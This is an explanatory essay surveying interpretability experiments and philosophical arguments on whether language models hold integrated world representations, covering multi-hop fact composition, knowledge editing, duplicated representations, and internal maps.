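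In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts and on practice questions that combined some of them. The model learned to answer new combined questions when their second fact had also been the second step in a practice question. Otherwise, it stayed near chance.

The linking entity, corresponding to Hay, was represented correctly by layer 5 in either case. The researchers confirmed this by replacing its activation with one from a different fact about the same entity, which left the answer unchanged once the model was well trained. The failures arose in the later layers. When a model answers a single question, its lower layers find the answer by layer 5, so the upper layers learn only to convert it into a word. A combined question requires the upper layers to look up another fact, which they have not been trained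 to do for most facts. When Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers to look up facts from activations instead of words, performance on the failed questions improved substantially. Reusing the same layers for both steps also worked.

This failure is a case of unreached structure. The model has both facts, and the failure disappears when it writes "Hay" and reads it back. This also explains part of how reasoning helps, since writing out an internal result turns it into an input that the lower layers can use.

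*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current open models do without reasoning. The researchers built chains of real facts from Wikidata, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, and kept a chain for a model only if the model could answer each step separately. The table shows the results for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models. When the facts were in the prompt, the researchers gave every entity an invented name and mixed in 16 decoy chains, so that memory couldn't help.

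| Facts to combine | From memory | From the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37–64% | 100% |
| 3 | not given here | at least 94% |
| 6 | 2–6% | 4–29% |

Some of the successes from memory may not involve combining facts, because the training text may state the answer directly. Detkov and colleagues removed chains that had a shortcut in Wikidata, but they couldn't search all the models' training text.

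Putting the facts in the prompt helps less with smaller models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a prompt of seven short sentences gave three people's birth years, matched other people to them by shared birth year, and ended with a question about when one of those other people was born. Most models did no better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but this advantage mostly vanished when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

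### Edited facts whose consequences stay the same

When facts change, developers would like to update a model without retraining it. Editing methods change the model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. If the model's knowledge is integrated, its answers to related questions should change too.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, compiled 5,000 edits with questions about their consequences. If an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, for example, the model should also say that he is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. Other questions combine the edited fact with a second one, refer to the subject by another name, or check that unrelated facts have stayed the same. The three editing methods they tested on five models usually changed the target fact but did poorly on most of the other tests.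 Stating the new fact in the prompt worked best, but still produced many errors.

Even the changes to the target fact may be shallower than they look. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited models with negated versions of the questions. A model that had learned the new fact should have stopped giving the new answer when the question was negated. The researchers concluded that most of the apparent success came from shortcuts, with edits pushing the model towards certain words whatever the question meant.

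Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, looked for the cause inside three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Qwen3). Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that a woman called Lena Hart is now a citizen of Japan. The model answers "Japan" when asked for her citizenship, but may name her old country's head of state when asked who her country's head of state is. After such edits, the models recalled 97–100% of the new facts but correctly answered only about 30% of the questions that combined a new fact with another fact. Before the edits, they had answered 51–54% of questions about the same chains of facts correctly. Many of the wrong answers repeated the edited fact, such as giving "Japan" as the head of state.

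Shi then examined the activation at the end of phrases like "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart". Qwen2.5 finishes retrieving the country at about layer 24 of 28. Before the edits, the activation at that layer was closer to the new country's than to the old one's in 23% of cases. Fine-tuning raised this to only 38%, so the later layers mostly still received the old country.

To test whether this caused the errors, Shi replaced that middle-layer activation with the one the original model computes when it reads the new country's name. Accuracy on a version of the questions rose from 21–28% to 54–55% in Qwen2.5, and reached 35–45% in Llama 3 and 45–51% in Qwen3. Using the activation for the old country or an unrelated country instead gave at most 20%.

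The model therefore still stores who leads Japan and can still use that fact. It fails because it represents Lena's citizenship twice. The new country determines the model's answer when asked for her citizenship, while the rest of its computation still uses the old one. Similarly, Park's small model learned new cities from distances alone and recorded them in a form that its other tasks couldn't use.

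Shi also added a term to the fine-tuning that pulls the activation for "Lena Hart's country" towards the activation for "Japan". The models then answered 62–71% of the combined questions correctly, better than with their original facts. This is one researcher's result on fairly small models, but the evidence is unusually direct because this change to the activation repaired the failure and a different change to it did not.

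### The same content in separate copies

Language models learn many facts in more than one language or notation. Ideally, training on a fact in English would help a model learn the same fact in Chinese. But when Howe and Wingate encoded text in separate vocabularies, a model with 42 million parameters needed about five times as many training steps with eight vocabularies as with one to predict equally well.

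When Howe and Wingate initialized every copy of a word with the same vector, the penalty for having several vocabularies disappeared. They could also train a model on one vocabulary, copy its word vectors to make up to eight vocabularies, and recover its original performance with only 2% more training. So a model can hold one structure for all the vocabularies, but ordinary training doesn't produce it.

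Translations didn't reliably help either. Howe and Wingate replaced part of the training data with passages that appeared in two vocabularies, one after the other. The models soon learned to translate almost perfectly, but with most numbers of vocabularies they kept learning everything else separately in each one. With eight vocabularies, they did begin to share what they learned, but a model with a billion parameters needed translations in half of its training data to do so. A model can therefore learn to translate between two vocabularies without merging what it has learned in each.

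A second experiment used 15,000 invented people, each described in a short biography and in questions and answers. A model trained only on the biographies recalled 83.8% of the facts in that format. When the training data also included the same facts as questions and answers, recall in the biography format fell to 18.8%, while recall in the question format was almost perfect. When the two formats used separate vocabularies, recall in the biography format was 51.5%. The second format took capacity away from the first instead of reinforcing it, which is strong evidence that the model stored the facts separately for each format.

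Real languages should be easier to connect than these vocabularies, since even English and Chinese share numerals and some names. But on Wikipedia text in both languages, models with 87 to 620 million parameters did only slightly better, at least early in training, than models that used a completely separate vocabulary for each language.

For larger models, Howe and Wingate cite a 2025 benchmark by Goldman and colleagues, who asked frontier models about facts that appear in only one language's Wikipedia. Without reasoning, the models consistently failed to recall these facts in other languages. The diagnosis differs from the one for the invented vocabularies, because a model may have only one copy of such a fact, which a question in another language doesn't reach.

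### Taxi routes through an impossible city

A model can also lack a coherent picture of the world even when almost all its answers are right. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models proposed legal turns almost every time, and a probe could usually recover the taxi's current intersection from the activations.

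The researchers then tested whether the models' predictions fit any single street map. If two routes end at the same intersection, a model should accept the same continuations after both. If they end at different intersections, it should accept some continuation after one that it rejects after the other. Models trained on the shortest routes between two points often failed both tests. When the researchers reconstructed the map that a model's routes implied, it included streets that don't exist, some running over others at impossible angles.

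Unlike a driver with a map, the model often fails to find another way when it is forced off its route. Replacing 1% of its chosen turns with other legal ones, as if the street ahead were closed, cut the share of valid routes from nearly 100% to about two-thirds.

The best explanation is that part of the map is missing, because a model can do well on ordinary routes without it. Models trained on random walks through the city, which include many more odd turns, had much more coherent maps and coped better with detours. The taxi model in which Beckmann and colleagues found a goal compass also learned from random rides, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. The earlier study also weakens the case for relying on probes, since a probe could recover the taxi's location from models whose overall map was incoherent.

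### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a model assumes when it has to go beyond its training data. Their test, called an inductive bias probe, gives a model a small amount of data on a new task and examines how it extrapolates. If the model has organised its knowledge around the real state of the world, it should treat two situations alike when their states are alike.

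They trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted future positions almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

- *F* is the force between the planet and its sun.
- *G* is a constant.
- *m₁* and *m₂* are their masses.
- *r* is the distance between them.

The formula that best described the model's predictions was nothing like Newton's law of gravity, and it changed with the sample of solar systems. The model could predict orbits without that law, much as Kepler described the planets' ellipses decades before Newton explained them. In the board game Othello, models tended to treat two positions alike if both allowed the same next moves, even when the pieces were in different places.

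The test measures how a model uses its knowledge on a new task, but its negative results don't prove that the structure is missing. Fine-tuning might teach the model the new task in a way that bypasses a structure it already has, as it did with Shi's edited facts. To tell whether the structure is missing or bypassed, a researcher could decode the planets' masses and distances from the activations before fine-tuning, then intervene on them and see whether the predicted orbits change as Newton's law requires.

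### Good outputs from fractured representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training may produce badly organised networks even when their outputs are perfect. Its evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture by calculating the colour of every point from its coordinates.

One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained new networks to reproduce pictures such as a skull and a butterfly, using gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights in many small steps. The two skull networks drew almost the same image. But when the researchers varied the weights one at a time, some weights in the Picbreeder network controlled meaningful features, such as how far the mouth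 was open. In the trained network, changing a weight tended to distort the picture in ways that didn't correspond to any feature.

Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network handles one thing, such as the symmetry of the face, in several unconnected places. It is entangled because the same weights affect things that should be independent. They suspect that large models have the same problem and that it limits how well those models generalise and learn new things.

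This is a conjecture, since a network that draws one skull doesn't need to learn about skulls in general. A language model has to fit a huge amount of text with a limited number of weights, which should favour reusing one structure for many facts, and the shared formats found in real models suggest that this often happens. Howe and Wingate's results are the closest evidence against such reuse. Their models also had a great deal of text to compress and could have learned a shared solution, but they learned the same material several times over.

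## When internal structure amounts to an integrated picture of the world

Language models contain internal maps and timelines, yet they fail questions that anyone with a map or timeline could answer. Whether such a model has an integrated picture of the world depends partly on what having one requires. Philosophers studied that question for people and animals long before language models existed, and some of their answers make this mix of structure and failure seem much less odd.

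### Resemblance that the system exploits

On one popular account, something inside a system represents something outside it partly because the two share a structure. The inner parts match up with the outer ones so that relations among the inner parts preserve a pattern of relations among the outer ones. The two sets of relations can be of different kinds. For example, a rat's brain has place cells, each of which fires most when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots have strong connections, so strength of connection corresponds to closeness. In Gurnee and Tegmark's map, a direction in the activations corresponds to north.

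The philosopher Iwan Williams argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that a structural match between a system's internal states and the world is not enough for representation, because such matches are easy to find. For example, brain cells differ slightly in colour, and with enough ingenuity their shades could be matched to the order of almost anything, but the shades represent nothing because no process in the brain responds to them. Drawing on Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Williams requires that the system exploit the match, which involves two conditions.

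- *Causal sensitivity.* Later processing has to respond to the inner relations.
- *Success relevance.* The system has to owe its success at some task to how well the inner relations match the outer ones. Distances between states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in a far-off galaxy, but that wouldn't help to explain how the frog catches flies.

Place cells plausibly meet both. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain runs through the cells independently of the rat's current movement to find the shortest way to a goal. This works only if the connections between the cells match the terrain.

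Causal sensitivity is close to the use test. As evidence for it in language models, Williams describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on questions about capitals. In certain layers, the model added a vector to its activation that changed the likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it could change the answer from "China" to "Beijing" and from "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". Often it only moved the right city up the ranking, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. When it does work, the model's answer depends on a relation between activations, the step from a country to its capital. Williams warns that this has to be shown separately for each kind of relation. A model that responds to such steps may not respond to distances, and nobody has shown that a model responds to distances between real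 places.

Success relevance is harder to establish. A model's activations might match the patterns in which people use place names, and match the Earth only because those patterns do. Williams proposes adjusting the activations to improve one match without improving the other, then checking which improvement helps the model more. This requires cases where the patterns of use differ from the geography. For example, Australia probably appears in text more often with Sydney than with Canberra. *More than Correlation* couldn't test the two matches separately, because it moved cities only towards or away from their true coordinates.

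Nobody appears to have run Williams's comparison, but Rohweder and colleagues' test on capitals that aren't their country's largest city is close. Their single matrix failed on almost half of these capitals, sometimes giving another city that people associate with the country, while the full model made no mistakes. So the structure they extracted seems to match word associations at least as much as political geography, and the model's success on these capitals comes from something else.

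### An octopus on the telegraph line

A more basic objection is that a text-only model does not represent the world at all. In a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, which Williams retells, two English speakers on separate desert islands talk by telegraph. A clever octopus taps the undersea cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and one day cuts the line and answers in place of one of the speakers. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts without any way to connect the message to coconuts. Bender and Koller think a model trained only on text is in the same position.

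Shared structure seems to avoid the problem because it doesn't require contact with the world. Someone who has only heard sailors talk could draw a chart that matches a coastline. But Williams points out that the problem returns once the system must also use the match to succeed at a task. A text-only model's tasks begin and end in text, so its success at them may not depend on matching a coastline.

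His answer depends on what the task is. Suppose that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. To decide which task a model has, Williams looks at the process that shaped its behaviour. Frogs snap at small black flying things because this habit fed their ancestors, so a frog that catches something inedible has made a mistake. Similarly, ordinary language-model training adjusts the weights according to how well the model predicted the next word, and it penalises false continuations only for being unlikely. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. This training discourages false answers partly because they are false, so telling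 the truth becomes part of the task.

Williams claims that a text-only model can represent the world in principle, and that whether a given model does so has to be tested by experiment. Even a model with only the first kind of training might work out the true capital as a step towards predicting what a writer with poor geography would put.

The argument from human feedback is the weaker part of Williams's answer. Raters reward what they believe, and in the Kraków story a rater who hadn't heard the news would mark "Warsaw" correct. Williams could reply that people's beliefs about capitals are mostly true because the world shapes them. But the world shapes what people write in much the same way, so training on feedback differs less from training on text than he suggests. His general point is stronger. What the map represents depends on what the model does with it, and where the map came from,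 the subject of much of the dispute over word statistics, doesn't settle the question.

### How many connections there are to grasp

A second tradition concerns what it takes to understand a subject, as opposed to knowing facts about it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) quotes Jonathan Kvanvig's view that to understand is "to grasp ... conceptual connections".

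Subjects differ greatly in how closely their facts are connected. Gurnee and Tegmark's world list has 39,585 places, and the roughly 783 million distances between pairs of them are all determined by just 79,170 coordinates. Someone who grasps this can work out distances that nobody has ever mentioned, while someone who had learned each distance separately would be missing nearly everything there is to understand. With a list of 39,585 people and their mothers, there is almost nothing to work out. GPT-4's trouble naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son counts against it mainly because it missed the one connection available, that if she is Tom Cruise's mother, he is her son.

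Grasp also comes in degrees. The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that even a model that isn't strictly true can provide some understanding. For example, treating a gas as tiny particles that don't attract one another helps us understand real gases. Beckmann and Queloz side with those who tie understanding to connections that hold in the actual world. On Elgin's view, a map with a typical error of several hundred kilometres can support some understanding of where Norway is relative to Italy, but none of where two neighbouring towns are relative to each other. On the stricter view, it's hard to say how much error a map can contain before it no longer supports understanding.

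Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding that research on the insides of models might reveal, each building on the one before.

| Kind | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing | The Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet |
| State of the world | Facts about different things, which may change | The board in a model trained on Othello games |
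| Principled | Many facts, through a rule that generates them | Adding numbers on a circle |

Anthropic researchers found a direction in the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet that is strongly active when the input describes the Golden Gate Bridge, in English or another language, or shows a picture of it. When they amplified this direction, the model kept bringing conversations back to the bridge, and named it when asked for the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

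The Othello model was trained only on lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C5", with no board and no rules. Researchers could still use probes to determine from its internal activations whether each of the 64 squares was empty, held the current player's disc or held the opponent's. When they edited the model's representation of a square, it chose moves that fitted the altered board. This board representation is closer to an integrated picture than a list of separate facts is, because whether a move is legal depends on many squares at once.

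An example of the third kind is a tiny transformer that learned addition modulo 113, in which the numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. For a long time it only memorised its training examples, but after about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers found that it had learned to treat each number as a rotation. To add 55 and 71, it turns 126 steps round a circle of 113 and lands on 13, and the same procedure gives all 12,769 possible sums.

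A direction for latitude is an example of the first kind, knowing that Lille is north of Marseille is an example of the second, and working out such a relation from the coordinates of two places would be an example of the third. The evidence from ordinary language models gets weaker from the first kind to the third. They encode latitude and often state locations correctly, but Llama 3 8B could barely tell which of two places is further north, even when it could state both latitudes. Park's small seven-task model probably comes closest to the third kind, though it didn't reliably extend its layout to new cities.

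Beckmann and Queloz also think models' understanding is unlike ours because models rarely solve a problem in just one way. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the sum is around 92, another determines that it ends in 95, and a third that it ends in 5. Together they give the right answer, although none carries out the whole addition. Even the Othello model seems to rely partly on local rules, such as one that applies only when a player has just taken a particular square.

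Many philosophers have held that the deepest understanding covers as many facts as possible with as few principles as possible, and some critics conclude that a collection of separate heuristics isn't understanding. Beckmann and Queloz answer that people need this simplicity because they can't keep a thousand rules in mind at once, whereas a model can.

That is a good reply to a complaint about untidiness, but a weaker one if simple principles also matter because they cover new situations. The taxi models trained on shortest routes had, in effect, many local rules about New York's streets, and they performed badly when forced off their routes. Thousands of small rules may work as well as a principle until circumstances change, so a test of understanding has to include unfamiliar situations.

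### Two maps in one head

In a 1982 paper, David Lewis described three inconsistent beliefs he had held about Princeton: that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained that his beliefs were in fragments, with different ones guiding him in different situations, and that he had never put all three together. Once he did, he changed his mind about the directions.

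Robert Stalnaker developed a similar view of belief in the 1980s. According to the announcement of a 2019 philosophy workshop, *Fragmentation in Mind and in Reality*, both views hold that a person can believe one thing and believe another without believing both together, because each belief belongs to a separate compartment. The models that knew Russ's spouse and the spouse's birthplace, but couldn't combine the two facts, behaved in much the same way.

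Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, propose a way of describing what anyone knows. In their example, Jack has a neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she's the person in 23-H, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he can't answer. If he believes that she lives there, he should be able to answer both questions, and if he doesn't, he should fail both. Elga and Rayo conclude that a list of beliefs can't describe Jack. The description also has to state the conditions under which each piece of information is immediately available to him, which they set out in an access table. The same kind of table can easily be used to describe language models.

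| Who | Condition | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Hears the name and needs the apartment | Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H |
| Jack | Hears the apartment and needs the name | Nothing relevant |
| GPT-4 | Reads "Tom Cruise" and needs his mother | She is Mary Lee Pfeiffer |
| GPT-4 | Reads "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and needs her son | Nothing relevant |
| Shi's edited models | Need Lena Hart's citizenship | She is a citizen of Japan |
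| Shi's edited models | Need the leader of Lena Hart's country | Often, that she is still a citizen of her old country |

If every question had its own row, an access table could become a useless list of reactions. Elga and Rayo therefore want rows narrow enough to account for what the person does, but broad enough to describe it systematically. Though they don't propose it, the number of rows someone's table needs could serve as a rough measure of how fragmented their knowledge is. Rewording a question made no detectable difference to Calderon and colleagues' models but reversing it did, so different wordings can share a row, while the reverse question needs its own.

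Elga and Rayo deliberately leave mechanism out of their access tables. They borrow a comparison with people who order books and care only that the books arrive quickly, not whether the seller stocks copies or prints them on demand. A system can therefore have an orderly internal map and an access table full of gaps. For example, a model's activations can contain a good layout of French cities even though the model fails to compare two of them. The model may not use the layout for that kind of question.

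Researchers can examine a language model's internal representations directly. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes two explanations of limited access. A mind may divide its information among separate belief-states, as Elga and Rayo hold, or it may have trouble processing the representations it has. Howe and Wingate's models, which stored the same invented biographies once as prose and again as questions and answers, look divided. Zhang and colleagues' transformer, which had both facts but couldn't look up the second one in time, seems to have a processing problem. The access table, which lists what information is available for which purposes, would be the same in both cases, but a divided model needs its copies joined, while the other needs a way to use what it already has.

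### Viewing the world in one way

Herrmann and Levinstein set out their four standards (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) for an internal mark of truth, by which a model distinguishes sentences it takes to be true from those it takes to be false. Such a mark is narrower than a map, and a model could encode the latitude of every city without marking any sentence as true. The standards still help with maps, especially coherence, which Herrmann and Levinstein require partly because it lets us understand a model as viewing the world in roughly one way.

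They use "coherence" to mean more than an absence of contradictions. A method that reads a model's beliefs that Paris is in France and that Proust was a French author should also read its belief that both are true. It should give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", since these describe the same situation.

We can also test a model's coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model that confidently denies both possibilities has gone wrong. Similarly, if a model states that Marseille is 660 km from Paris, Paris is 260 km from Brussels, and Marseille is 1,100 km from Brussels, at least one figure must be wrong, because the route through Paris would be only 920 km. Larger sets of distances are a much stricter test. Ten cities have 45 distances between them, and 17 suitably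 chosen ones nearly determine the rest, so a model that had learned 45 separate figures would have many opportunities to contradict itself. Vafa, Chen and colleagues used a similar check to show that the taxi models' map of the city was impossible.

In judging accuracy, Herrmann and Levinstein follow a principle from the philosophy of interpretation. Someone trying to understand a stranger's language should start with what the stranger surely has right, such as whether it's raining, before moving to harder subjects such as monetary policy. On this principle, a model's poor map of obscure sites in New York shows little about whether it represents location at all, but it does show something about how far the map extends.

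Marks and Tegmark found weak evidence against uniformity: in some cases, the direction for truth seemed to differ even between positively and negatively phrased statements about cities. But Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity largely so that researchers can find and read beliefs, and they expect its form to change as tools improve. A model might track truth in a scattered way that today's probes miss, so a lack of uniformity counts less against a model than incoherence would.

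The use standard is hard to apply to beliefs, because more true beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two would give different answers. Use is easier to check for location, since a change in a city's position implies particular changes in its distances from other places. Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect perfection on any of the standards. They note that human beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either, and that we still find it useful to call them beliefs.

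### Maps, orreries and simulations

In an August 2024 lecture, *Language Models as World Models*, the MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas compared three models of the solar system.

- *A map* shows the sizes of the planets and their distances from the Sun. It answers many questions with little further work, such as how much further out Saturn is than Mercury, and nobody has to write each answer down beforehand. It can't show where the planets will be in three weeks.
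- *An orrery* is a mechanical model with a crank. Turning the crank moves the planets forward in time, so it can predict the next eclipse. But the builder has fixed the orbits, so it can't show what would happen if Earth and Mars swapped places.
- *A physical simulation* calculates how every body pulls on every other. It can answer the question about Earth and Mars, at the cost of far more computation and much more work to set up.

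On this scheme, being a model depends on which questions something can answer and how much work its user has to do. Andreas placed language models somewhere between maps and orreries when they produce ordinary text, and thought they might move further along the scale when they could write out intermediate steps or use tools. Reasoning models have since become common, so language models' place on the scale has probably shifted.

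Much like an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, the transformer that Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained on planetary orbits could predict positions but not forces.

Andreas uses the same comparison to explain why edited facts don't spread. When researchers edit a model's stored facts so that Sundar Pichai runs Apple, its picture of Google doesn't change to match. He likens this to tearing out one piece of a map, pasting it elsewhere and expecting the rest to rearrange itself. A map can be consistent without having any way to remain consistent after a change. He hoped for models that have no internal contradictions even when working as maps, and whose beliefs include whatever follows from them.

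The comparison leaves out how the structure is used, though. A paper atlas puts every town on a common scale and fixes how all of them are related, including pairs that no traveller has ever compared, so it would easily pass the shared format and global layout tests. But nobody would credit an atlas with an integrated picture of the world, because that depends on a reader who measures distances, plans routes and adds new roads. A language model has to use and update its representations itself, in its later layers or in the reasoning it writes out.

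### From structure to integration

A good layout in the activations is therefore not enough, and the model must also use it in some way. It is less obvious whether transfer is necessary too. The Manhattan taxi model that Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas studied steers by an internal compass, and altering the compass alters the route. The model uses this one structure for one job, which seems enough if the picture is only of how to get across Manhattan. But imagine a bird with an accurate inner chart of the stars, which it uses only to fly south every autumn. We could say that the bird navigates by the stars, but we would hesitate to say it knows its way around the sky. We usually expect people to be able to apply their picture of the world to questions they weren't prepared for, and that requires at least some transfer.

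Requiring a system to use every relevant fact it knows on every question would be too strict a test of integrated knowledge. Elga and Rayo illustrate this with the puzzle of whether any English word ends in "mt". Most people find it hard, even though they know how to spell "dreamt". If such failures ruled out integrated knowledge, nobody would have it.

### From failure to fragmentation

For the same reason, we can't conclude from a wrong answer alone that a model has only isolated facts, since the same argument would apply to people. Lewis had three incompatible beliefs about two lines on a map, yet he was an excellent philosopher and could presumably still find the railway station. A failure is evidence of fragmentation only when the model demonstrably has the relevant information but can't use it. Even then, it shows fragmentation of a degree and kind that people share.

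Models might differ from people in whether their corrections last. When Lewis noticed the conflict, the correction stayed. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Rayo and Elga hold that ordinary thinkers can be rational without seeing everything that follows from their beliefs, but that they should often engage in trains of thought that make their state of mind more unified. Models do something similar when they reason before answering and so recover facts that they couldn't recall directly. But a standard model's weights don't change while it reasons, and as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, it starts each new conversation in the same state. If it works out in one conversation that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise, it will have to work that out again in the next, unless the product around it saves a note.

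This difference is real, but it has more to do with how a model's knowledge grows than with how well that knowledge fits together at any moment. A person who can't form new memories after an injury can still have a thoroughly integrated knowledge of the town they grew up in.

### The sceptic and the defender

*LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a dispute over what a network trained on text learns. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that it learns a "compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world. Researchers such as Subbarao Kambhampati attribute its success more to "approximate retrieval" from an enormous store of training text. The most effective sceptic accepts that the network has internal maps, and can even accept that they are compressed and abstract, but disputes whether they are usable.

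The sceptic argues that compressing text produces rough maps whether or not anything needs them, and that models use them only in some cases, alongside thousands of local rules. Quanta Magazine compares the result to the blind men's partial impressions of the elephant and says it lacks robustness. Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, contrasts this with Alan Turing's chess program, which based everything it did on a single model of the board, updated after every move. Language models, the sceptic argues, have no equivalent. Shi's edited models could call Lena Hart a citizen of Japan and then answer as though she weren't, which couldn't happen if both answers came from the same representation. Tenenbaum (2026), a cognitive scientist, argues more broadly that language models are useful models of how people process language, but that thinking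 also involves modelling the world, which language alone won't supply.

A better reply than pointing to the maps again is that the chessboard standard fits Turing's program, whose world has 64 squares, but not Lewis or Jack. People manage with several partial pictures that they reconcile when they have to, and a standard that only a chess program meets isn't the one we use for understanding.

The defender can then ask the sceptic why repairs work as well as they do. Replacing a single activation corrected many of the answers from Shi's edited models, matching starting vectors let Howe and Wingate's models share what they learned, and a few worked examples can get a model to start using a layout it had not relied on. If the facts were isolated, there would be no existing structure for these small changes to connect. On this view, much of the structure is already there but the model lacks a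 way to reach it, like a person on the verge of remembering "dreamt".

The sceptic can fairly answer that a researcher made most of those repairs, and that a picture isn't yet integrated if someone else has to connect it. I think that is right for the edited facts, where the model had no way of discovering the problem. The objection is less convincing when the model makes the connection itself by reasoning, as Lewis did with Nassau Street.

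Experiments can measure what remains in dispute. A researcher could tell a model that a bridge has closed, then ask it for a dozen routes without mentioning the bridge. Sceptics expect the model to keep sending people over the bridge unless each question mentions the closure, while defenders expect most of the routes to change.
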